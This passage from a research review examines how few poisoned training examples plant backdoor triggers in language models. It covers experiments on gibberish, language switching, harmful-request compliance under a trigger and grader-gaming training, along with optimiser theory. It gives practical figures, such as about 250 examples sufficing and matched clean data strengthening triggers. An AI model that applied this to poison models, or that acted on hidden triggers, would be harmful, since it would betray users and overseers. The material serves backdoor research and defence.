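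In these comparisons, the larger models also had more clean data. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out a weakening effect of the extra text, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. The extra runs partly separate the two factors by giving models of the same size different amounts of text. The 600-million-parameter model learned the trigger from similar numbers of examples whether it trained on 6 billion, 12 billion or 24 billion tokens, so added clean text made little difference by itself, at least over that fourfold range.

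### Switching languages in a half-trained model

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a more specific one, a switch from English to German, in the open model Pythia 6.9B. Its developers published intermediate checkpoints and the state of the training program, so other researchers can resume pretraining at many points. Souly's group resumed it about halfway through and mixed batches containing trigger examples with clean batches.

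The researchers varied both how often batches contained trigger examples and how many of the examples in those batches were trigger examples, so that the overall share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger success rate again depended mainly on how many trigger examples the model had trained on. Runs with a lower share went through more clean text before reaching a given number of trigger examples, but had about the same success rate at that number.

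The density of trigger examples within a batch had some effect. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so densities of 10%, 25% and 50% meant roughly 100, 250 and 500 trigger examples per batch. At the higher densities, the model needed more trigger examples in total to reach the same success rate, possibly because it took fewer gradient steps on them. Souly and colleagues do not expect this to matter much outside the laboratory, where a batch would rarely contain many trigger examples.

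In another test, they took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into ordinary pretraining and trained each on batches made up entirely of trigger examples. With the learning rate held constant, all three switched languages reliably after four batches, so four times as much earlier training on clean text had not made the trigger harder to learn.

Four full batches, however, contain about 4,100 trigger examples, roughly 16 times the 250 that worked in the gibberish experiment. The behaviours and models differ, so packing the examples together may not account for the whole difference. The figure of 250 comes from one behaviour and one way of spreading the examples, but in Pythia too, the amount of clean data had little effect on the number of trigger examples needed within a given set-up.

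### Trigger examples in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Each dataset also contained ordinary instructions and, for every trigger example, one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate, which depended mostly on the number of trigger examples.

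Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The model needed more trigger examples than Llama to reach a high success rate. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so the cause could be the training method, the learning rate or the size of the model.

They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 trigger examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. To describe the small remaining effect of dataset size, they had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the results:

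trigger success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of trigger examples. The formula implies that a dataset of 100,000 requires only about five more trigger examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. It is less reliable for the total number of trigger examples needed. It predicts an 80% success rate with 32 examples in the smallest dataset, but the model needed more in practice. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and their formula for Pythia does not depend on dataset size.

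The learning rate affected the number of trigger examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 trigger examples to exceed 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. A hundredfold increase in data changed the number only slightly. Llama also needed more examples at lower learning rates.

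The order of the examples also affected the result. When all the trigger examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, after thousands of clean ones, 100 were enough for the model to learn the behaviour but 20 were not. When they came at the start, 20 were enough, although later clean examples largely removed the behaviour. The clean fine-tuning had apparently made the behaviour harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The result limits their main claim, because clean data made little difference when they mixed it evenly with the trigger examples but did make a difference here, when a long stretch of it came first.

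### Near-miss triggers

A model that responds to a trigger string may also respond to similar strings. Souly and colleagues tested for this by measuring near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Clean accuracy is the same measure for inputs without any trigger, and a perfect backdoor would score 100% on both.

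Both scores stayed high in the fine-tuned Llama models. One model, trained on 100 trigger examples in a dataset of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so similar strings still set off the behaviour about 7% of the time. The Pythia models trained on a mixture of trigger examples and clean text were also precise.

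The Pythia checkpoints trained on full batches of trigger examples were less selective. They still continued ordinary text in English, but more of the near-miss strings made them switch to German. When training on clean text resumed, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned almost to 100%, while the response to the real trigger declined much more slowly. The model seems to have learned a loose version of the trigger first and narrowed it later, even though the clean text was ordinary pretraining data with no near-miss strings added.

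Other researchers have narrowed triggers by including training examples that contain only part of the trigger and show normal behaviour. Without such examples, part of a trigger can be enough to produce the behaviour. In the "James Bond" experiment, "James" alone worked 43% of the time. A near-miss test also checks only the strings it includes, so a model that ignores an unrelated name may still respond to a misspelling of the trigger name.

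### Gaperon and Apertus

Souly's largest training set, 260 billion tokens, is small by current standards. Two groups have put harmless triggers into models trained on trillions of tokens for others to study, but only one group's triggers are known to work.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Each model has two triggers made of three Latin words, one for switching from English to French and one for switching to German. The training data contained 25,600 trigger examples for each language, spread throughout pretraining, and each model trained on every example once. The team tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents collected after the training data.

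| Model | Success rate, French trigger | Success rate, German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the German trigger worked almost as well as the French one, although German made up less than 1% of the training mixture. A trigger can therefore switch a model into a language that makes up little of its training data. Success rose with model size, but the models also differed in how much text they were trained on, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

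Godey and colleagues also list the triggers' share of all training tokens as between 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. They label these values as percentages, which cannot be right, because the 51,200 examples would then contain about a million tokens in total, or 20 each. That is too few for a passage of English followed by a continuation in another language. If the values are plain fractions, each example has about 2,000 tokens and the triggers' share is 0.0025% to 0.005%.

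That is close to the share in Souly's smallest model, but the number of examples per trigger is about 100 times as large. Gaperon shows that a trigger can take hold when the model trains on each example only once among trillions of tokens, but not that a few hundred examples would have been enough. It also cannot show whether the number or the share matters, because neither was especially low.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared Gaperon's triggers with fake ones, also made of Latin words, with the same number of tokens per word. They used this comparison to find the parts of the network that respond to the real triggers. These overlap with the parts that normally encode the output language. They do not report how often the fakes worked, so the comparison does not show how often a similar phrase would make Gaperon switch languages.

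The other group, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), tested a much smaller number in *Apertus*. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training data included 50 invented conversations, each appearing twice. In these conversations, a user asks a question in English followed by a trigger, and the assistant replies in German. The team kept the number very low to limit side effects and to explore a scale that nobody had studied.

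Antoun and colleagues mention in a footnote that the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, and suggest that there were too few trigger examples. The footnote gives no success rate, so the trigger may still have had a weak effect.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Trigger examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600M to 13B | 6–260 billion | 100 | Failed |
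| Souly and colleagues, 600M to 13B | 6–260 billion | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Gaperon, 1.5B to 24B | 2–4 trillion | 25,600 per trigger | 89.6–99.3% success |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | 15 trillion | 50, each included twice | No reliable response in early tests |

Too few examples is a plausible explanation, since 100 presentations were also too few for Souly's models. But Apertus also differed in that it saw the trigger examples only in the early stages of pretraining, and at least 6 trillion tokens of other text followed, so it may have learned the link and then lost it.

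The developers also used Goldfish loss, which makes it harder for a model to memorise passages word for word. It leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss, choosing them based on the preceding text so that it omits the same tokens from every copy of a passage. This probably did little to keep Apertus from learning the trigger, because the model still trained on about 98% of the German tokens. But nobody has trained Apertus with more trigger examples, with trigger examples later in training, or with an ordinary loss, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

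### Clean examples as contrast

Clean data might dilute the trigger examples, but it can also help a model learn the trigger, because it shows what happens when the trigger is absent.

Suppose every training example comes from a user called Michael, asks for a list of numbers and has an answer written in an unusual style. The model could learn to tie the style to either the name or the request for numbers, because both appear in every example. If the training data also includes other users who ask for numbers and get ordinary answers, only the name distinguishes the examples with the unusual style.

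Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this contrast can determine whether a model learns a backdoor. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions.

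The copy trained only on Michael's 5,000 lists never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Extra training time does not explain the difference, because training for as long on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, without the other users' lists, raised the rate to at most 4%.

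Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in three settings that do not involve hidden traits of this kind:

| Behaviour on inputs with the trigger | Trigger examples only | With contrasting clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads a marked digit as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

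In the second row, 600 trigger examples paired the name Michael with outdated names of American birds. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names made the model write in a 19th-century style for Michael, whatever the subject. Clarke and colleagues found that the AI judge scoring the answers was lenient, so the exact rates are less certain than the fact that they rose.

The trigger in the third row was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to care only about passing a grading script. The trigger examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, and the test was whether the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Every run used 970 training examples, so clean examples replaced trigger examples instead of adding to them. When only 194 were trigger examples, the rate of misaligned answers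 under the trigger prompt was more than twice as high as when all 970 were. The untrained model's rate under the same prompt was 4.3%. A differently worded prompt that resembled the trigger also set off part of the behaviour, with a rate of 9.5% compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

The last row is a variation on the BadNets experiment. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The network learned to classify new patched images of those digits as 7, with or without correctly labelled, unpatched images of the same digits in its training data. Those unpatched images did affect how often it classified patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the network was trained on only the patched images and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate was 9.8%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised it to 60.5%.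 Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. The clean examples that helped the trigger work on other digits were therefore those that matched the patched examples in everything but the patch and the label.

Closely matched examples also worked best in the language models. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists of numbers with general instructions reduced the success rate to zero. In the misalignment experiment, closely matched examples gave a rate of 15.7%, one general set of instructions gave 9.7%, and mathematics problems gave no increase.

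Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple regression model. It predicts the behaviour from two features, the task and the trigger, and has a penalty on large coefficients. A name makes up little of a prompt, so Clarke and colleagues assume that the trigger's feature is far smaller than the task's. A small coefficient on the task can then account for the behaviour at little cost. With trigger examples alone, the regression therefore attributes the behaviour almost entirely to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out. The share of the behaviour that carries over to a conversation with the trigger but a different task is

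L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of trigger examples, m the number of clean ones and q how closely the clean examples match the trigger examples, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalties on the two features, and Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 trigger examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, it rises to 0.76. With only 100 trigger examples, it cannot exceed 0.06 however many clean examples there are.

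The formula therefore predicts a minimum number of trigger examples, and one appeared in the experiments. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 trigger examples before it began to answer in German. The formula also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, a mixture of trigger and clean examples works better than either kind alone. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero with no trigger examples, peaked at 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and returned to zero when they made up all of it. With perfectly matched clean examples, the formula would put the peak where trigger examples make up about 50% of the data.

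The formula does not explain every result. Google's Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more trigger examples with no clean ones, but L stays close to zero under the formula in that case. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

Adding clean data made little difference in Souly's experiments but a large difference in those of Clarke's group. All of Souly's mixtures already contained examples of normal behaviour without the trigger, so more clean data would add little. Pretraining data is full of ordinary text that does not turn into gibberish, and the Llama datasets had one refusal for every trigger example. Clarke's group started with no such examples and tested the models on tasks unlike those in the trigger examples. The Pythia checkpoints trained on full batches of trigger examples fall between these cases. They learned to switch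 languages without any clean examples in those batches, but they had already trained on a great deal of ordinary English and responded less precisely to the trigger.

In other studies, clean data weakened a backdoor or made it more precise. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which trigger examples had to make up about 5% of the human preference data to produce a general backdoor. In another experiment, a model trained on 90 examples of a persona adopted it for all inputs, but adding 3,000 ordinary answers confined it to inputs with the trigger. Even in Clarke and colleagues' own German experiment, adding more clean lists eventually lowered the success rate, once a batch contained fewer than one trigger example on average.

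Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and fine-tuned nearly all of them with LoRA adapters, so they have not shown that missing contrast would prevent a large model from learning a trigger in pretraining. They also found that a single copy of Qwen3-8B could learn five pairings at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

### How far the constant count extends

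The evidence for a near-constant count is strong within Souly's experiments, but they included only three counts in pretraining. Since 100 examples failed and 250 worked, the minimum lies somewhere between them. It could have risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest with the same results. The models progressed similarly during training, which makes such a large rise less likely but doesn't prove that the minimum is exactly constant.

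The range of models and datasets is also limited. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Apertus 8B trained on almost 1,900. In Souly's largest run, 250 trigger examples came about one billion tokens apart. The same number spread over the 15 trillion tokens of Apertus would be 60 billion tokens apart, giving the model much more time to forget each example before seeing the next. Gaperon shows that triggers can work in training runs of this length, but it used so many examples that they were only about 80 to 160 million tokens apart.

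The count also depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from 50 to 90 examples, while Qwen3-8B needed about 500 to learn the same behaviour from lists of numbers, and Gemma 3 4B needed a few thousand. The count can still be constant when only the amount of clean data changes, but a dataset with fewer than 250 such examples is not necessarily safe.

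The target behaviours in these experiments were also all simple. A model can already produce gibberish, switch languages and comply with requests, or can learn to with little training, and each behaviour involves a single choice about whether to do it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a series of harmful actions only in certain circumstances, would require more examples.

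## Why does the number of repetitions matter more than their share of the data?

The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained learned its trigger from 250 examples, as did the smallest, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. If the extra clean text had diluted the examples' effect, the larger model should have needed more of them. The way gradient descent works may explain why it did not. Training on one example changes the model's response to another only through weights that affect both, and most clean text barely changes the weights that affect the response to a rare string. The share of trigger examples matters when clean text does change those weights, or when the training procedure steadily shrinks them.

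### How training on one example affects another

Let g(x) be the gradient of the model's loss on example x, with one slope for each weight. A gradient step on another example, z, moves the weights by −η × g(z), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on x changes by each weight's slope times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights:

change in loss on x ≈ −η × [g₁(x) × g₁(z) + g₂(x) × g₂(z) + …] = −η × g(x) · g(z)

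The sum in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. When it is positive, the step on z also lowers the loss on x. When it is negative, the step raises the loss on x, and when it is zero, the loss on x doesn't change.

If z is a second copy of x, the inner product of their gradients is the squared length of g(x), so a small training step on z lowers the loss on x unless the gradient is already zero. This effect is reinforcement. Different examples that teach the same link between a trigger and a behaviour can reinforce each other in the same way. Interference is the change in the loss on x that all the other examples cause. A small step on one of them raises the loss on x when the inner product of its gradient with g(x) is negative.

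Suppose every gradient has length 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. One repetition of x lowers its loss by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The effect of an unrelated example depends on the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.1, the unrelated example raises the loss on x by 0.004, so ten such examples undo one repetition. At a cosine of 0, unrelated examples don't change the loss on x, however many there are. Two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, positive or negative. Real gradients are not random, because all English text shares grammar and common words, but a large network can still learn many examples that barely affect each other.

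Over a run with k trigger examples and n clean ones, the effects add up roughly as follows:

total fall in the trigger examples' loss ≈ η × (k × R − n × C)

R is the average reinforcement from a trigger example, and C is the average harm from a clean one. If C is zero, only the number of trigger examples matters, however much clean data there is. If C is above zero, the trigger examples outweigh the clean ones only when k/n is greater than C/R, so their share matters. R and C both change during training, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows that whether the count or the share matters more depends on how close C is to zero.

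### A weight that only the trigger uses

A model with one adjustable weight shows the case where C is exactly zero. It gives the target behaviour a probability p, calculated from a score s:

s = b + w × t

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The constant b is −6, which makes the behaviour's probability 0.25% on ordinary inputs, and w starts at zero. On a trigger example, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p), so each training step raises w by a × (1 − p), where a is the step size. On a clean example, t is 0, so the slope is zero and w does not change.

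With a step size of 0.1, the probability of the target behaviour on an input with the trigger rises like this:

| Trigger examples so far | Probability of target behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 170 | 90% |
| 250 | 94% |

The table is the same whether there are a thousand clean examples or a trillion. Learning slows towards the end because an example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient.

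Clean examples still provide the contrast that Clarke and colleagues studied. In this model, those examples keep b low, which stops the behaviour from spreading to inputs without the trigger.

The model also predicts that halving the step size doubles the number of trigger examples needed. The fine-tuning experiments match the direction of this effect but not its size. Cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number needed by a factor of 4.5, instead of the predicted 16.

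### When the share begins to matter

The first complication is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each update, including updates on clean data. The next table assumes a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, so w loses a millionth of its value to decay per update. Each run gives the one-weight model 250 trigger examples, spaced further apart than in the run before.

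| Updates between trigger examples | Length of run in updates | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 million | 43% |
| 100,000 | 25 million | Under 1% |

The share of trigger examples falls tenfold from each row to the next. The first drop weakens the backdoor by five percentage points, and the next two eliminate it. The backdoor fails when the run is long enough for decay to remove a large part of any weight that training does not renew, which here takes about a million updates. As with forgotten passages, the result depends on the number of repetitions in short runs and on the spacing between them in long runs.

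*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports an effect of this kind in a real model, Apple's 270-million-parameter OpenELM. Across several versions trained with different amounts of weight decay, stronger decay hardly changed the loss on common tokens but raised it considerably on rare ones.

The second complication is overlap with clean data. Suppose that the trigger also turns up by chance in a small fraction r of clean documents, where normal text follows it. The model then has k examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour and about r × n that do not. However long training lasts, the best it can do is match the proportions:

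p = k / (k + r × n)

If the trigger occurs in one clean document per million, 10 million clean documents contain about 10 conflicting cases, and 250 trigger examples can raise the probability to at most 96%. A billion clean documents contain about 1,000 conflicting cases, which lowers the limit to 20%. For a made-up string that never occurs elsewhere, r is zero and there is no such limit. Partial overlap, such as a token shared with ordinary words, should have a similar but weaker effect.

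The fine-tuning results give a rough idea of how small the interference was for one trigger. By the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 99,000 extra examples raised the number of trigger examples needed by only about five. If interference caused all of that increase, each clean example undid about one twenty-thousandth of a trigger example's effect. At that constant rate, a dataset of 10 million examples would need about 500 more trigger examples. The fitted formula predicts only three or four more, because in it the requirement grows as the logarithm of a logarithm. The experiments stopped at 100,000 examples, so we can't tell from them which prediction is right.

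### A case where dilution works

Dilution does occur with ordinary text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven standard tests into pretraining data and compared models' accuracy on them with accuracy on similar questions left out of training. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which is 20 tokens per parameter. At 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, 12 copies had no detectable effect.

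A larger model made more of each copy. With 7 billion tokens of text, four copies added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 for one with 1.6 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues then let model and data grow together at the Chinchilla ratio:

| Parameters | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
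| 774 million | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

The copies' share of the data fell about thirteenfold from the first row of the table to the last, yet their effect grew and then levelled off. Adding more text did weaken the effect, but this isn't visible in the table because the models also got larger, which more than made up for it.

The same cancellation could explain why the number of examples needed to plant a trigger stays constant. At a fixed model size, Souly and colleagues compared training runs only up to twice the Chinchilla amount of data. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments with test questions, the effect was still strong at that amount and had disappeared at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Clean data should also interfere more with test questions than with a made-up trigger, because test questions have much more in common with other text.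 Nobody has put both test questions and triggers into the same model and then trained it far beyond the Chinchilla amount.

Bordt and colleagues attribute the dilution to forgetting and use weight decay to calculate the minimum amount of forgetting. If an update has learning rate η and the decay setting is λ, weight decay leaves a fraction 1 − η × λ of what earlier training added to the weights. Multiplying these fractions over all later updates gives the share of an early contribution that would remain under decay alone. The models forgot faster than decay alone would cause, so gradients from new data must also have erased part of what they had learned. From published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data it saw at the start of training.

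### What Adam does to rarely used weights

Few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam, or AdamW, its version with separate weight decay. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of recent squared gradients:

change in weight = −η × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The division gives a weight with small gradients about as large a step as one with large gradients, which helps the model learn rare words. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on rare tokens in its experiments, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency.

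Now suppose that Adam trains the weight w from the one-weight model. Between trigger examples its gradient is zero, so both running averages fade to almost nothing. Then a trigger example arrives with gradient G. A setting called β₂ controls how quickly the average of squares forgets, and at 0.95, the value for the Pythia models, 5% of G² enters that average. Leaving out the averaging of gradients for simplicity, the step is

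η × G / √(0.05 × G²) ≈ 4.5 × η

The gradient's size, G, cancels out under Adam, so each separate appearance of the trigger moves the weight by about the same distance. Ten trigger examples in one batch move it no further than one would. How far Adam moves a weight that only the trigger uses therefore depends mainly on how many updates include trigger examples.

Adam has a less helpful effect on weights that receive small opposing gradients between appearances of a rare example. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) works this out for the last layer of a language model. Training raises a token's score a great deal when it is the right answer and lowers it slightly when it is not. Under plain gradient descent, these steps balance when the token's predicted frequency matches its true frequency. Adam's average of squared gradients is largest just after the token appears,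 which reduces the upward step. The average then fades until the token next appears, which enlarges the small downward steps.

Kar calculates the resulting balance for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, when a token appears at regular intervals:

predicted frequency / true frequency ≈ κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

κ = updates between appearances × (1 − β₂)

κ compares the wait between appearances with the length of the optimiser's memory, which is 1/(1 − β₂), or 20 updates at β₂ = 0.95. A token that appears once per memory length settles at 77% of its true frequency, one at κ = 5 settles at 22%, and one at κ = 10 at 3%. Lowering the learning rate does not change the balance, because it reduces the upward and downward steps equally. The bias is worse when appearances are irregular. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens, those near κ = 5 ended at about 3% of their true frequency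 instead of 22%.

Bigger batches reduce the problem because they contain more occurrences of each rare token. With batches of 4,096 tokens, κ passes 1 for any token rarer than about 1 in 83,000. With Pythia's two-million-token batches, the threshold is about 1 in 40 million.

Kar's result concerns how often a model predicts a token, not how a trigger sets off a behaviour, so the formula should not be applied directly to backdoors. But the same imbalance should affect any weight that clean text pushes slightly the wrong way. Adam cannot enlarge a clean gradient that is exactly zero on a trigger's weight, but it can turn a tiny one into a substantial push during a long gap between trigger examples. In that case the spacing of the trigger examples, and therefore their share of the data, matters again.

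### Reinforcement and interference in Pythia

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured whether memorised text escapes interference, using Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared recitation, the word-for-word memorisation of frequent passages (more than five occurrences in the training data), with recollection, the memorisation of rare ones (at most five). Two control groups, one of frequent passages and one of rare ones, contained text that the final model could not reproduce.

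The gradient rule above is exact only for infinitely small steps. Eichin and colleagues make it exact for real ones by averaging the gradient of x along the straight line between the old and the new weights. They also divide each AdamW update into the contributions of individual training sequences, the carry-over from earlier gradients, and weight decay. The effect of each contribution is a product of three factors:

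change in loss on x = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of the contribution) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the averaged gradient, which measures how strongly the loss on x changes with the weights. Alignment is the cosine between that gradient and the contribution. Positive alignment lowers the loss and negative alignment raises it.

In the model with one billion parameters, sensitivity and update size followed similar courses in all four groups. Self-alignment, the alignment of a passage with the update it causes, differed more between the groups. For most of training it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. If sensitivity and update size are equal, one more copy of a passage therefore lowers its loss about twice as much for a typical recited passage as for a control.

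For recited passages, alignment with the rest of the training data was positive until about update 128, turned negative by update 256 and kept falling until the end of training. For recollected passages and controls, it stayed close to zero for most of the run. Weight decay also worked against the recited passages. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrite recited passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. Recollected passages lie in directions that other data hardly affect, so a few copies are enough.

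In the earlier formula, C is close to zero for recollected passages and above zero for recited ones. A rare trigger would be easy to learn if it resembled a recollected passage, but Eichin and colleagues did not study triggers.

The explanation is also incomplete. Frequent passages that the model failed to memorise faced little interference, so frequency alone does not cause it. The negative alignment might result from strong memorisation rather than explain why a passage needs many copies. If a model predicts an unusual passage with great confidence, that confidence can fall further when other text pulls its predictions back towards normal. The choice of passages also affects the comparison, because recollected passages were included only if the model had kept them despite few copies. Rare passages that suffered heavy interference would have been forgotten and left out.

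The evidence is also somewhat limited, with only 32 passages in each group. Pythia's developers did not save every update or, for these checkpoints, the optimiser's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at saved checkpoints. They inserted their passages into the batches, estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences and left out the carry-over from earlier gradients. The results therefore show the effect a copy would have had at each checkpoint, rather than the effect of the actual copies during training.

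A check on separate passages gives the measurements some support. A simple classifier predicted with 84.4% accuracy whether the final model would memorise a passage, using the model's loss on that passage at update 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training. Adding alignment, sensitivity and update size raised the accuracy to 90.6%. The damage from other data and from weight decay was weaker in larger models. This could help explain how a larger model can offset dilution by more text, as it did in Bordt and colleagues' experiments.

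### Statistical theories of trigger learning

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are points in a high-dimensional space that form two noisy clusters, one for each class. A share π of the points in one class is shifted by a distance α in a fixed direction and given the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. A single artificial neuron then learns to separate the classes.

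If the neuron can only add up its inputs, the trigger examples shift its weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to π × α, where π is their share of the data and α is the trigger's strength. A new input with the trigger lies a distance α along that direction, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to π × α². The trigger strength must therefore grow as π^(−1/2) to keep the push constant as the share falls.

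A neuron that learns features does better because, in this model, it also has a squared term that responds to one direction, and training aligns that direction with the trigger. The term's size is proportional to π × α², and it multiplies the squared displacement, which contributes another factor of α². The push is therefore proportional to π × α⁴, so the necessary strength grows only as π^(−1/4) as π shrinks.

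| Reduction in trigger share | Increase in strength without feature learning | Increase in strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

Results on artificial data and three image datasets matched both exponents. An ordinary neural network also needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features than when its features were frozen.

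Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the constant count that Souly's group found. But their theory assumes unlimited data, so it includes the trigger examples' share of the data but not their number. In the theory, a trigger of fixed strength becomes less effective as that share shrinks. On their artificial data, even with feature learning, a trigger of strength 3 succeeded 67% of the time at a share of 5%, 47% at 2% and 30% at 1%.

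The gap is larger over the range of Souly's pretraining runs, in which the share fell by a factor of about 22. In the theory's limit for small shares, with a clean accuracy of 93%, a trigger that worked 63% of the time at the highest share would work only 9% of the time at the lowest, compared with about 7% for an untrained trigger. The success rate would stay constant only if the trigger were 2.2 times as strong in the largest model. Larger models may represent a string more strongly, but nobody has shown this. The theory therefore helps explain why triggers need so few examples, but not why the number stays the same.

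The one-weight model explains where the two accounts part. In Seddik and Seddik's data, clean inputs also vary along the trigger's direction, so any weight on that direction causes errors on clean inputs, and those inputs push back. Their formulas measure the trigger's strength relative to this variation. As the variation shrinks to zero, the relative strength grows without limit and the share stops mattering. A string that never appears in clean text comes close to that extreme. (Their discussion states that triggers are cheaper in directions where clean data vary widely, but the formulas imply the opposite.)

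Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also find that the model is most sensitive to triggers in directions where clean data vary least. Their main result is that a stronger trigger in training can work less well. They varied its strength in the training data but kept it fixed in testing. In linear classifiers, the weight that the model gives the trigger follows a curve of the form

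weight on trigger ≈ A × α / (B + C × α²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the share of trigger examples. The weight rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. A very strong trigger makes its examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to get them right. With common loss functions, their gradient then almost vanishes and training stops increasing the weight. When the weaker test trigger appears, that small weight is not enough to change the answer.

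Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a small pattern in the corner of 5% of the training images. Accuracy on clean images rose with the strength of the trigger. Text triggers usually have the same form in training and in use, so the mismatch in this experiment has no exact counterpart in text. The underlying cause still applies, because an example contributes little to training once the model handles it well, whether because the trigger is very obvious or because the model has trained on that example many times.

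### Do the steps have to come one after another?

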